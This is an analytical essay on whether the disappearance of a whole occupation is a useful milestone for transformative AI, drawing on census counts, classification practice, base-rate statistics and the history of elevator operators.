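# Whole-occupation elimination versus task automation as a milestone for transformative AI

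## Tasks, occupations and what counts as elimination

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do, and it nearly always takes over some of an occupation's tasks rather than all of them. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, gives the example of weaving. Machines automated 98 percent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, yet the number of weavers grew because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. An occupation can therefore still employ many people when machines do most of its work, but not when they do all of it. Automation rarely goes that far. Bessen found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation.

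That record bears on whether the end of a whole occupation is a good milestone for judging how close artificial intelligence (AI) is to transforming society. This milestone is a natural candidate because it is concrete and looks easy to check. Whether it is a good one depends first on what the terms used to define it mean, and several of them are less precise than they seem.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

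A task is a distinct unit of work, such as connecting a call or reading a scan. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from its instances, such as one contract review. AI can handle some instances of a task while people handle the others, so even the statement "AI does this task" may be only partly true.

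The International Labour Office (2007) defines a job as a set of tasks and duties for one person, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. An occupation is therefore a bundle of tasks that statisticians have chosen to put under one name and code. The US list has 867 occupations at its most detailed level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* gives the example of "coronary care unit staff nurse", a job title that the agency counts under the occupation "registered nurses", so no occupation would disappear from the list if every coronary unit in the country dismissed its nurses.

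Partial automation means that machines take over some of an occupation's tasks, or reduce the labour those tasks need, while people do the rest. The occupation can grow if customers buy much more when the price falls, as they did with cloth, but otherwise it shrinks. For the job to run without a person, machines have to do all of its core tasks, meaning those that cannot be skipped. Elimination goes further than this, and means that employment in the occupation falls to zero or close to it, mainly because of automation.

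Fast progress on tasks does not show how close an occupation is to elimination. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which draws on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output, found that AI's ability on text-based tasks is widespread and improving rapidly, and that substantial disruption is possible in the near future. But it warns against concluding that all occupations built on such tasks will disappear, and notes that it measured capability, not adoption.

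### What "transformative AI" means

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition leaves open whether the AI resembles a human mind, but it sets a very high bar for impact. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky was writing for, later explained that people often confuse transformative AI with a "4th industrial revolution", a term that typically refers to something much smaller.

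Because so much in that wording is a matter of judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, which AI could satisfy in any of three ways:

- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition on this scale.
- They could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half of its wages.
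- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

Only the clause about jobs and wages concerns employment, and it depends on what AI can do, not on whether any employer has dismissed anyone.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish three levels of transformative AI. "Narrowly transformative" AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. "Transformative" AI changes most of life, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the radical level.

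Economists have also defined transformative AI by its effect on growth. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal use the term in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* for AI that increases growth in total factor productivity by at least three to five times its historical average. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Their companion text, *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, instead describes the technology by its abilities, borrowing Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the strictest definition, machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans and without help, so every occupation is by definition open to automation once transformative AI exists.

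None of these definitions requires any occupation to have lost all its workers. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues model, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output grows 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Every occupation on the census list could still employ people in a scenario like this.

### Four events that share one name

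A prediction that AI will "automate" an occupation could refer to any of four events. An invented occupation helps to distinguish them. Suppose a country employs 12,000 tide clerks, who read the water level at a harbour gauge, write it in a log and tell pilots whether a ship can come in.

| Event | Year, for tide clerks | What mostly sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| The occupation becomes fully automatable | 1984 | What machines can do, and at what price |
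| One harbour runs without clerks | 1991 | One employer's costs and appetite for risk |
| Employment falls close to zero | 2019 | Old equipment, law, contracts, retirements |
| Statisticians drop the category | 2028 | The calendar for revising the list |

In 1984 a sensor with a radio link can do all three duties better than a clerk and for less money. No harbour has bought the sensor yet and no clerk has lost a job, but the occupation is already fully automatable by the definition in a 2024 survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* counts an occupation as fully automatable once unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than people, and it told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Its "full automation of labour" is the point at which this holds for every occupation.

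The first harbour to do without clerks does so in 1991, when it has to rebuild its quay anyway. The seven-year delay is unsurprising. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that adopting AI costs firms much more than the model itself, because they also have to pay for managerial know-how, reorganisation and process redesign. It is unclear whether "more cheaply" should include those costs. If it should, the tide clerk became automatable somewhat later than 1984, and at different dates in different harbours.

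The other harbours follow slowly. Some wait for their old gauges to wear out. Others have promised not to dismiss anyone, so their clerks leave by retiring. A shipping law still requires a clerk's signature in the log until parliament repeals it. By 2019 fewer than a hundred clerks remain.

An occupation can keep its code after most of its workers are gone, as with tide clerks, partly because classifications are revised infrequently. The last two revisions of the US Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) took effect in 2010 and 2018. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*, the current revision began with a request for comments in June 2024, and agencies will start using the new list in 2028. The government intends to consider further revisions every ten years after that, so an occupation that emptied in 2029 could keep its own category until 2038. The committee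 in charge has no fixed minimum size for a category. It considers whether surveys can still collect data on the occupation, and it tries to keep data series unbroken. Workers without a category of their own go into a residual group with "All Other" in its title.

Four careful people could date the automation of the tide clerk to 1984, 1991, 2019 and 2028, each referring to a different event. These events can also happen in a different order. An employer can dismiss its staff before the machine is good enough to replace them. Statisticians can merge or redefine an occupational category while the people in it carry on as before. For example, the 2024 request for comments raised possible changes to the code for public safety telecommunicators, who answer emergency calls, but reclassifying them would not change how call centres operate.

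### Other ways to lose an occupation

Even when employment in an occupation has collapsed, automation may not be the reason. One alternative is technological obsolescence, in which the service itself is no longer wanted. Tide clerks, for example, could vanish because engineers dredge the harbours so deep that no pilot needs to know the tide. Bessen puts telegraph operators in this class. Demand can also fall without any great change in technology, and Bessen's example is the boardinghouse keeper.

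Harbours might instead post the gauge reading on a screen for pilots to look up, which passes the work to the customer. Bessen treats the airline ticket kiosk in this way, since travellers now do what ticket agents did and the total labour per ticket may not have fallen. Or a cheap camera link might let clerks in another country read the gauge, and the clerks at home would lose their jobs to them.

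Work can also move to a neighbouring occupation, which makes the categories harder to separate. Before the 1980s, a designer drew a page and sent it to typesetters, who pasted it up and sent it back for corrections. Desktop publishing software automated some of the typesetting and made revisions quick enough that designers preferred to do the rest themselves. The number of typesetters fell while the number of graphic designers grew. These changes came partly from automation and partly from work moving between the trades, but a census table shows only the total for each occupation.

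The line between automation and self-service is not sharp either. Passengers in an automatic lift press the buttons themselves, so a little of the operator's work passed to them. It is still reasonable to call this automation, because the machine took over nearly all the rest. Whether automation was the "main cause" of an occupation's disappearance is always a judgement of this sort, which someone has to make before the occupation can count as eliminated.

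### Why "fully automated" is hard to pin down

Even when nobody disputes the cause, it can be unclear whether the work has become fully automatic, because some person usually remains near it. Suppose twelve people in one control room watch the sensors in every harbour and step in when a reading looks wrong. Machines have removed 99.9 percent of the clerks' jobs, but under a strict definition the occupation survives. The twelve might stay for a very long time, since they cost little compared with one grounded ship. The date the last of them leaves depends on small sums of money, or on a law that requires a person to be responsible, and has little to do with how good the sensors are.

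Relaxing the rule creates another problem, because someone still decides that the harbour should measure the tide, and someone is liable if the measurement is wrong. If setting goals and carrying liability count as doing the job, no job that serves human purposes can ever be fully automated. Otherwise, someone has to define where supervision ends and the job begins, and people with different views of AI will draw that line in different places.

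The set of tasks that makes up a job can also change. Firms decide which tasks to combine in one position, and *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models this choice as a trade-off: broad jobs require workers with more skill, while narrow jobs require more coordination between workers. In one of its examples, a firm gives two successive tasks to one person because splitting them would leave an expensive specialist idle during the hand-over. If AI takes over the first task and a person only has to check the result, that step no longer requires the specialist's skill, so idle time costs less and the firm has less reason to combine the tasks. In the same model, AI that makes tasks narrower gives firms a reason to make jobs broader. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) adds that AI can take over one task and leave a narrower human job when the tasks are only loosely tied,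 but that strong ties can keep the tasks together.

Whether an occupation counts as eliminated depends partly on its official definition. In the US system, everyone in an occupation must perform the duties in the first sentence of its definition. If that sentence says that tide clerks read gauges, the occupation has no workers left once sensors do the reading, even if the same people stay on to look after the sensors. If a committee rewrites the sentence to say that tide clerks "oversee tidal measurement", the occupation continues to exist with most of its old work gone. Where a job straddles two occupations, the coding rules assign it to the one that requires more skill, so automating the more skilled half of a job can move its holder into a different occupation in the statistics without anyone being hired or dismissed.

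*Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay on how to choose tests of AI progress, calls milestones of this kind "self-polluting" because, as AI improves, job descriptions shift toward whatever it cannot yet do, which makes the milestone harder to reach. One remedy is to fix the list of tasks, as Karnofsky did by specifying the tasks that made up most jobs in 2016. Later changes in what workers do then don't affect the milestone, but employment data can no longer show whether it has been met. Someone has to test machines on a list of tasks that fewer and fewer people still perform.

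### Tests for an indicator

An indicator is an observable event or number from which people infer how capable AI is or how far its effects have gone. To be worth watching as a sign of transformative AI, it should pass five tests:

- People who disagree about AI can agree on whether it has happened. For an occupation, that takes a fixed definition, a threshold for "close to zero", a named source of data and a rule for deciding the cause.
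- It tracks what AI can do, and does not move mainly with something else, such as wages, law or the calendar of a statistical office.
- It comes early enough for someone to act on it.
- Forecasters can predict it with better results than guesswork.
- It rarely gives a false alarm or a miss. A false alarm would be an occupation that disappears when AI is nowhere near transformative. A miss would be transformative AI arriving while the occupation is still full of people.

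The tests for a good milestone conflict with each other. *Toward Better AI Milestones* argues for real-world work over proxies such as chess or the bar exam, which are easy to mark but turned out to be poor guides to general ability. However, milestones based on real work also reflect everything else that affects employment. The essay includes the displacement of workers in a given job among its milestones, but warns that for many jobs displacement will lag behind capability, because regulation and ordinary friction slow the deployment of AI that is already good enough.

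The tide clerks show the same tension. The 1984 event is the closest to pure capability but the hardest for an outsider to observe. The 2028 event is on the public record, but by then it provides almost no information about sensors. An employment indicator falls between the two, and its usefulness depends largely on the length of the gap after 1984. That gap matters more if a sudden technical advance could have radical effects with no lesser transformation beforehand to serve as a warning, a possibility that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take seriously.

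## Counting lost occupations in the census

Every US census of the twentieth century classified workers differently, so nobody can simply look up which occupations of 1950 still existed in 2010. Bessen used tables from IPUMS, a University of Minnesota project that translates the occupation codes of one census into those of another. A code can vanish from these tables while people still do the work, because statisticians combine an occupation with others once it becomes too small. Bessen therefore looked at every 1950 occupation that had since changed its name or merged into a broader category, and judged what had happened to it.

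Many of the 271 occupations had disappeared, but he attributed only the loss of elevator operators largely to automation. Boardinghouse keepers and telegraph operators disappeared because demand for their services fell, whereas people still wanted to ride elevators after the operators were gone.

Counts of the 1950 occupation codes differ slightly. Bessen (2016), in *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, gives 270, and another tally gives 269. This hardly affects the result. It matters more that IPUMS had to merge the list into 230 categories to get a consistent series across the century, so about forty codes disappeared for purely statistical reasons.

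### The base rate

Following 271 occupations for 60 years gives 271 × 60 = 16,260 occupation-years. Automation eliminated one occupation in that period, so the chance of it eliminating a given occupation in a given year was about 0.006 percent.

A rate based on a single event is very uncertain. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution, which for one event gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.0002 to 0.034 percent a year. At the top of that range, the expected number of eliminations over the 60 years would be 5.6, and the chance of seeing one or none would be only 2.5 percent. The true rate could therefore be more than five times the estimate without making Bessen's result very surprising.

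The total of 16,260 occupation-years is also a little too high, because an occupation that vanished for some other reason could no longer be lost to automation. If a third of the occupations had vanished halfway through the period, 13,550 occupation-years would remain and the rate would be 0.0074 percent. That correction is small compared with the width of the interval.

At this rate, a given occupation has about a 0.06 percent chance of being eliminated within ten years, or 0.34 percent at the top of the interval. But the current US list has 867 detailed occupations. If the same rate applied to each, the chance of losing at least one within ten years would be about 41 percent. A single elimination in the next decade would therefore be weak evidence that anything unusual was happening, unless someone had named the occupation in advance.

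Because the count is so low, one changed verdict doubles the rate. This is how the figures move if more of the 1950 occupations belong in the automation column:

| Occupations lost to automation, 1950–2010 | Annual rate | 95 percent interval | Expected losses per decade among 867 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bessen's count) | 0.006% | 0.0002–0.034% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.012% | 0.0015–0.044% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.010–0.072% | 2.7 |
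| 10 | 0.062% | 0.029–0.113% | 5.3 |

Even if the correct count of occupations lost to automation were ten instead of one, such losses would still be rare. The claim that automation seldom eliminates an occupation on the census list is therefore fairly robust, although the exact count of one is not.

### What the codes leave out

The count could easily have been two if the 1950 census had given bowling pinsetters their own code. Tens of thousands of young men and boys set up the pins by hand until the company AMF developed a machine for it in the 1940s, as Atkinson and Wu recount in *False Alarmism* (2017). Bowling then boomed as it became cheaper, so pinsetting was automated by the same standard as operating a lift. But the census counted pinsetters within a wider group of recreation attendants, so their work could end without any occupation on the list disappearing.

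A finer list of occupations would show many more losses. Atkinson and Wu name thirteen job titles that existed in 1939 just for making phonograph records, including the needle lacquerer, the matrix-bath attendant and the sieve gyrator, who crushed and sifted shellac. Few if any people are sieve gyrators now. Most of these titles probably disappeared because the product did, so counting them would add more to the losses from technological obsolescence than to those from automation. Still, automation should eliminate narrow titles more often than broad ones, since someone who does only one or two tasks has nothing left to do when a machine takes them over. If every task had its own title, the elimination rate for occupations would equal the automation rate for tasks. The 0.006 percent therefore depends partly on how broadly the Census Bureau drew its categories in 1950.

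Because of how occupations are coded, searching the census tables for zeros can also turn up losses that never happened. The number of decorators and window dressers grew for at least 70 years up to 1960, then fell to zero in the 1970 data. Atkinson and Wu treated this as a recoding and left it out of their calculations. They also found 3,765 college presidents and deans in 1930, none in 1940 and 5,728 in 1950, so they used the midpoint of the 1930 and 1950 figures for 1940.

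Assigning a cause is harder than spotting a bad code. The number of film projectionists peaked at 31,000 in 1940. Television then reduced demand by drawing audiences away, and multiplex cinemas later saved labour by letting one projectionist run several projectors. If the occupation vanished, it would be hard to say which was the main cause. Household servants raise a similar problem, because the vacuum cleaner and the washing machine saved labour but also moved the work to the householder. Atkinson and Wu count that decline as technological, while Bessen classes shifts to self-service separately from automation. Trade is another possible cause, and Atkinson and Wu simply assumed that it accounted for half of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2000 and 2010. They describe their verdicts on technology as judgement calls.

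Because the count starts in 1950, the 271 occupations also exclude any that machines had already ended by then, and those that were nearly gone had little time left in the sample. Applying the same codes to earlier years does not solve this. Atkinson and Wu's data begin in 1850, but one of their two series sorts everyone by the 1950 categories, so a trade with no equivalent in 1950 is counted only as part of a broader group. The 1950 categories also miss any occupation that arose after 1950 and ended before 2010.

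Finally, an occupation can keep its name in the census even after much of its work has disappeared. In an earlier draft of his paper, Bessen notes that partial automation changes the nature of an occupation, and he cites evidence that occupations come to include fewer routine tasks over time. Atkinson and Wu give the example of car mechanics. Older cars needed frequent tune-ups to adjust mechanical settings, and electronic systems have removed much of that work, but mechanics in 1950 and 2010 share the same code. Counting codes is therefore almost no help in estimating how much of the work people did in 1950 had been automated by 2010.

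### Ninety percent, ninety-nine percent and zero

Bessen tested whether a category had disappeared, which involves no fixed percentage of jobs lost. A forecast needs one, and the choice greatly affects how long elimination takes. If employment falls by the same proportion every year, losing 99 percent of the jobs takes twice as long as losing 90 percent, because employment has to fall to a tenth of its original level and then to a tenth of that.

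Three occupations that shrank between 2000 and 2015, according to Atkinson and Wu, show how long it could take to eliminate an occupation. The last two columns give the number of years from 2000, assuming each occupation keeps shrinking at its average rate.

| Occupation | Change, 2000–2015 | Years to lose 90% | Years to lose 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −57% | 41 | 82 |
| Travel agents | about −50% | 50 | 100 |
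| Data-entry clerks | −41% | 65 | 131 |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions. The number of travel agents, for instance, rose again between 2010 and 2015, perhaps because people were travelling more. But the table shows that a forecaster could be right about the date of "90 percent" and wrong by half a century about "99 percent" for the same decline.

A threshold also needs to be defined in terms of either the number of workers or their share of employment. US employment in the census data grew from 39.2 million in 1910 to 129.7 million in 2000. An occupation whose share fell by 90 percent over that period would have lost only about two thirds of its workers.

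Census data become unreliable when an occupation is close to disappearing. There were 114,473 elevator operators in 1950, so a 99 percent loss leaves 1,145. Researchers often work with samples of 1 percent of the population, in which a group that size would appear as about eleven people, and chance alone could make it look 50 percent smaller or larger. Coding errors can also make an empty occupation appear to have workers. If clerks had wrongly assigned one worker in 100,000 to such an occupation in 2000, it would have appeared to employ about 1,300 people. "Close to zero" is therefore a more sensible criterion than zero, and for a small occupation, a survey may be too imprecise to show whether even a 99 percent loss has occurred.

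Changes in who counts as a worker can also affect an occupation's census count. The Census Bureau series on detailed occupations from 1900 to 1970 covers people aged 14 and over, but for 1970 it also gives figures for those aged 16 and over. An occupation that employed many teenagers, as pinsetting did, would appear to shrink when the minimum age rose.

### Settling a forecast with official codes

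The history of the Standard Occupational Classification suggests that waiting for the government to delete an occupation from its list is a poor way for forecasters to judge whether the occupation has been eliminated. The government first issued the list in 1977 and revised it in 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of detailed occupations rose over that time from 662 to 867, with a net 27 added in the 2018 revision. The list has grown because revisions split and add categories, and information technology and healthcare were among the areas that changed most in 2018. Net figures can hide deletions, and they don't measure how many occupations machines have ended.

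Revision is also slow. A committee of federal agencies, chaired by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, collects public comments, does its own research, and sends recommendations to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that makes the final decision. The 2018 revision took more than five years. For the 2028 list, the bureau closed the first round of comments in August 2024 and scheduled the final version for 2027. The date of a deletion is also ambiguous, because a revision's official year is the year agencies start using it, not the year the government publishes it.

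Published categories can also disappear between revisions of the official classification. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Upcoming occupational and industry aggregations in the May 2017 Occupational Employment Statistics* announced that the agency's employer survey would replace 21 detailed occupations with 10 combined ones. This changed neither the official classification nor the work people did. A forecast that resolved when an occupation "no longer appears in the published statistics" could therefore have come true that year for any of the 21.

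A better rule would specify in advance the survey, the version of the codes, the starting level of employment, the percentage loss required, and how to translate the old category if a revision splits or merges it. The committee wants new occupations to map easily onto the 2018 list, which would help with that translation. The forecaster would still have to name a person or panel to decide whether automation was mainly responsible, because no rule about codes can establish why the jobs were lost.

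### Large changes with few disappearances

The same census data that show a lack of eliminations also show enormous change in the labour market. White-collar and service workers, excluding servants in private households, rose from 24 percent of US employment in 1910 to 75 percent in 2000. Farmers were the largest of eleven broad occupational groups in 1910 and among the smallest by 2000, though farming stayed on the list throughout. Railway brakemen also declined very sharply, partly because machines took over some of their work and partly because demand for railways grew slowly.

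Atkinson and Wu's study puts a number on this reshuffling. The think tank that published it, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues for faster technological change, and the report's message is that fears of disruption are overblown. Its main measure, "churn", compares the change in each occupation's employment with what would have happened had the occupation grown at the same rate as the whole workforce. Atkinson and Wu add up these gaps, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divide by total employment at the start of the decade:

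churn = Σ |ΔEᵢ − gEᵢ| / ΣEᵢ

Here Eᵢ is employment in occupation i at the start of the decade, ΔEᵢ is its change over the decade, and g is the growth rate of all employment. If the workforce grows 10 percent and an occupation grows 4 percent, that occupation adds 6 percent of its own size to the total, even though it has lost no jobs.

With the 1950 categories, churn exceeded 50 percent a decade between 1850 and 1870. It stayed above 25 percent from 1920 to 1980, then fell to about 20 percent in the 1980s and 1990s and 14 percent in the 2000s. With the more detailed 2010 categories, churn in the 2000s was 18 percent. As with eliminations, measured churn depends on how finely the categories divide work.

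Atkinson and Wu conclude that churn has reached a historic low, but their most recent figures cover only five years, while the others cover ten. They report 6 percent for 2010 to 2015 with the old categories and 10 percent with the new ones. At the same pace for a full decade, these figures could reach about 12 and 20 percent, the second slightly higher than the 18 percent of the 2000s. Doubling probably overstates the result, because some occupations that grow in one half of a decade shrink in the other, but the evidence for a continued fall after 2010 is still weaker than their conclusion suggests.

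The longer slowdown has better support. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) built their own measure of churn and also found that disruption has slowed in recent decades. On their measure, the most disruptive period was 1940 to 1970, when farm employment was still collapsing and manual workers were moving from the railways into production. Most of that period falls within the 60 years in which Bessen counted one occupation lost to automation, so tracking only eliminated occupations would have missed nearly all of the disruption.

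In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller (2021) compiled the job titles that appeared over eight decades and linked them to census records. They estimated that most employment in 2018 was in kinds of work added since 1940. After the finished study was published, Autor told SciTechDaily that about six in ten jobs people do today did not exist in 1940. Until 1980 most of the new work was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services.

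The 60 percent and 1 in 271 figures don't show that technology creates occupations far faster than it destroys them, because they have different units. The first is a share of workers and rests on detailed job titles, while the second is a share of broad categories. "Airplane designer" could enter the census as a new title without any existing code going out of use, and a title can disappear while its code remains. A fair comparison would need an inventory of lost titles, with the number of people who held each one.

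New jobs do not necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones either. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), which uses data up to 2023, finds that new work goes disproportionately to younger and more educated people, even within the same occupation and industry. It also pays a premium that lasts beyond a worker's first years. Official statistics are slow to register such jobs, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues, so the growth of new work may be no easier to track in real time than the loss of old work.

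### Why the rate may not carry over to AI

The 0.006 percent comes from a period when machines could do only some kinds of task. Research that Bessen cites found that computers mainly took over routine tasks, which follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down. Most occupations also include other tasks, so people still had work to do. Current AI systems can write, program and interpret images without anyone spelling out the rules, so part of the reason automation stopped short of eliminating whole occupations no longer applies.

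Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied two centuries of technology and occupations. In their model, demand for workers falls sharply when a technology applies to most of what an occupation does, as automatic switching did for telephone operators. A tool with a narrow use, such as software that files expense reports for academic economists, has a much milder effect. The economists spend the time they save on their other tasks, and employers may even want more of them. The historical rate of occupation loss may be a reasonable guide if AI resembles the expense software, but not if AI reaches most tasks in an occupation at once, because that rate comes from narrower technologies.

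The statistical interval does not prevent that mistake. Its upper limit of 0.034 percent accounts for chance in a small sample, but it assumes that the underlying rate is constant and that losses are independent. A single general-purpose system could affect many occupations within a few years, and eliminations would then cluster.

One reply is that computers are a general-purpose technology too, and the years from 1950 to 2010 include the mainframe, the personal computer and the web, yet only one occupation on the list was lost mainly to automation. In Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away*, Bessen said the idea of automating entire jobs is unrealistic about both technology and the complexity of human work. He was more cautious in writing. In 2016 he allowed that AI might become able to automate jobs completely, though he doubted that this would happen to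 more than a few occupations in the near future. He also pointed out that weavers eventually lost their jobs to further automation, once cheaper cloth no longer increased demand enough.

A census count can also lag because eliminating an occupation can take decades. Atkinson and Wu date the development of the self-service lift to the 1920s and the near disappearance of elevator operators to about 70 years later. If AI had already put dozens of occupations on the same course, a census count in 2026 could still show only one eliminated occupation.

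## Elevator operators, the one clear case

Early passenger elevators had an operator who drove the car, judged when to slow it so that it stopped level with the landing, worked the doors, and told passengers what was on each floor. Elevator operator is the one occupation in Bessen's count that automation largely ended, and enough patents, advertisements and news reports survive to date the automation of each task separately. Inventors began to automate the driving in the 1880s, yet the number of operators kept growing until about 1950.

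### From push buttons to operatorless offices

Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the architectural historian Lee Gray, begins with John H. Clark, a Boston engineer who applied in 1886 for a patent on an elevator with two electric buttons, one for up and one for down. The rider had to hold the button for the whole trip and let go at the right floor, so the design still relied on a person's judgement. Andrew Coyle's 1891 design had a button for each floor, and one press sent the car there and stopped it. However, it could serve only one passenger or group at a time, because the weight of anyone in the car disabled the call buttons on the landings. Cyprien Mailloux patented another system in 1895, which he meant for "unskilled persons", especially in private houses.

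Tall office buildings were harder to automate. Their elevators ran faster, which made it hard to stop level with the landing, and people on many floors wanted a car at once. Automatic levelling solved the first problem in the early 1920s. In 1925 three engineers at the elevator manufacturer Otis applied for patents on systems that solved the second. With "collective control", as people soon called it, the car stored every call and picked up all the passengers going its way. Where several cars ran side by side, only one answered each call, and more cars started up as demand grew.

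One of the 1925 designs had no operator. Another kept an operator, who pressed the floor buttons, started the car, worked the doors and had a panel of override switches. Elevator World interprets the panel as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large, fast elevators. A third design, for department stores, stopped automatically at every floor, where the operator opened the doors and announced the goods on sale.

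Otis began advertising collective control in 1926, in versions with and without an operator. According to Gray, a key difference was that cars with an operator had power doors, while passengers in the operatorless version had to open and close the doors by hand. Otis did not explain why, and Gray suggests that the power doors of the time may have been too crude to be safe without an operator. Manual doors were a small nuisance in an apartment house but would have been a serious one in a busy office tower, because a passenger who walked away without closing the door could leave the car stuck at that floor.

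Wages already gave building owners a reason to want elevators without operators. An Otis representative told a convention of building managers in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Some owners compromised with "dual control", in which an operator ran the elevator during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers ran it themselves the rest of the day.

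Nichols, who worked for Otis, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless elevator to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas (*The Evolution of Elevators*). People had already been riding without operators in houses and small apartment buildings for half a century, so Dallas was first only as a new office building where nobody had to drive the cars or work the doors. A second office building with the same Otis system opened in New Orleans a few months later (Southeastern Architectural Archive, 2011), and its owners wanted the system partly to save on staff.

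### The rise and fall in numbers

The Census Bureau series on detailed occupations shows how little the early inventions affected employment.

| Census year | Elevator operators in the US |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 13,000 |
| 1910 | 25,000 |
| 1920 | 41,000 |
| 1930 | 68,000 |
| 1940 | 87,000 |
| 1950 | 97,000 |
| 1960 | 77,000 |
| 1970 | 37,000 |

The levels are approximate, since another estimate for 1950, 114,473, is almost a fifth higher, but the trend is clear. The number of operators grew more than sevenfold in the fifty years after inventors had worked out how to run elevators without them. It then fell by 18 percent in the 1950s, after adjusting for a change in the census categories, and by 52 percent in the 1960s. The series ends in 1970. If the decline had continued at its 1960s pace, the occupation would have lost 90 percent of its 1950 workforce by about 1988 and 99 percent by about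 2020.

New York had a large share of these jobs. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), which retells a press report from that November, cites union president Thomas Shortman's figures of 35,000 operators in the city in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71 percent.

The union's figures are hard to reconcile with the census. If the decline had been steady at the union's rate, New York would have lost about 22,000 operators by 1960, more than the whole country lost. Perhaps most of the city's losses came after 1960, the number of operators was still growing elsewhere, or the union counted differently from the census.

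### Which task came last

The operator's job consisted of about seven tasks, and machines or other people took them over at very different times.

| Task | What replaced the operator | When |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Floor buttons and a controller that stops the car | 1890s in small buildings, mid-1920s in large ones |
| Levelling | A second, slower motor that brings the car to the landing | Early 1920s |
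| Dispatching | Collective control, then sensors to detect a full car | 1925–26, early 1950s |
| Doors | Passengers in small buildings, automatic doors in large ones | 1890s, 1948–50 |
| Safety | Door interlocks, stop buttons, emergency telephones | 1890s to 1950s |
| Greeting and announcing | Recorded voices | 1954–55 |
| Watching who came in | Doormen with cameras | By 1963, in some buildings |

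Driving the elevator gave the occupation its name, but it was one of the first tasks that a machine could do. By 1926 Otis could also automate levelling and most of the dispatching. Large office buildings kept operators for another 24 years, until the doors could also work safely by themselves. Because the job lasted until its last core task was automated, anyone who measured progress by the share of tasks automated might have expected it to disappear much earlier, within a few years of 1926.

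Some of the operator's work was so minor that it hardly looked like a task until the operator was gone. For example, an operator with a full car drove past the people waiting on the next floor. Automatic cars at first detected a full load by weight, but the engineer Charles Lerch thought this unreliable because passengers' weights vary. In 1953, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, he applied for a patent on a floor of spring-mounted panels that measured how much of the floor people were standing on. He also invented a signalling system to warn people on the landing that passengers were about to leave the car. A building in San Antonio installed the system in 1954, using a light fixture that another firm had designed to flash the word "OUT".

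Operators also judged when to close the doors, since they could see whether someone was still stepping in. In 1950, Otis announced doors that could sense a passenger electronically and reverse before touching anyone. Otis (1960) was still advertising them for fast operatorless elevators, claiming that seconds saved at each stop added up to hours.

### Did the 1945 strike cause the change?

In a popular account, a strike led to the switch to automatic elevators. According to *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015), a US public radio story, the automatic elevator existed by 1900, but people hated it and walked back out when they saw no operator. In 1945, a strike by New York's elevator operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners then demanded a change, and the industry set out to persuade the public that elevators without operators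 were safe.

The strike was large. Keller (1945) reported in *Trade Union Notes*, a column in a socialist newspaper, that union members had voted 6,780 to 199 to strike at 5,000 Manhattan buildings. They walked out that September. On the fifth day, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945), the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration. The first operatorless office building opened five years later, so the timing is at least compatible with Henn's account.

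But New York had been through a similar strike in March 1936, when more than 10,000 operators stayed out for two weeks. The Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936) reported that they went back to work in 2,500 buildings. Owners did not switch to automatic elevators afterward, and the national number of operators was higher in 1940 than in 1930, and higher again in 1950. At the time of the 1936 strike, owners of busy towers could not yet buy an operatorless elevator with automatic doors. The first two office buildings to use one were in Dallas and New Orleans, not in New York, where the strikes had taken place.

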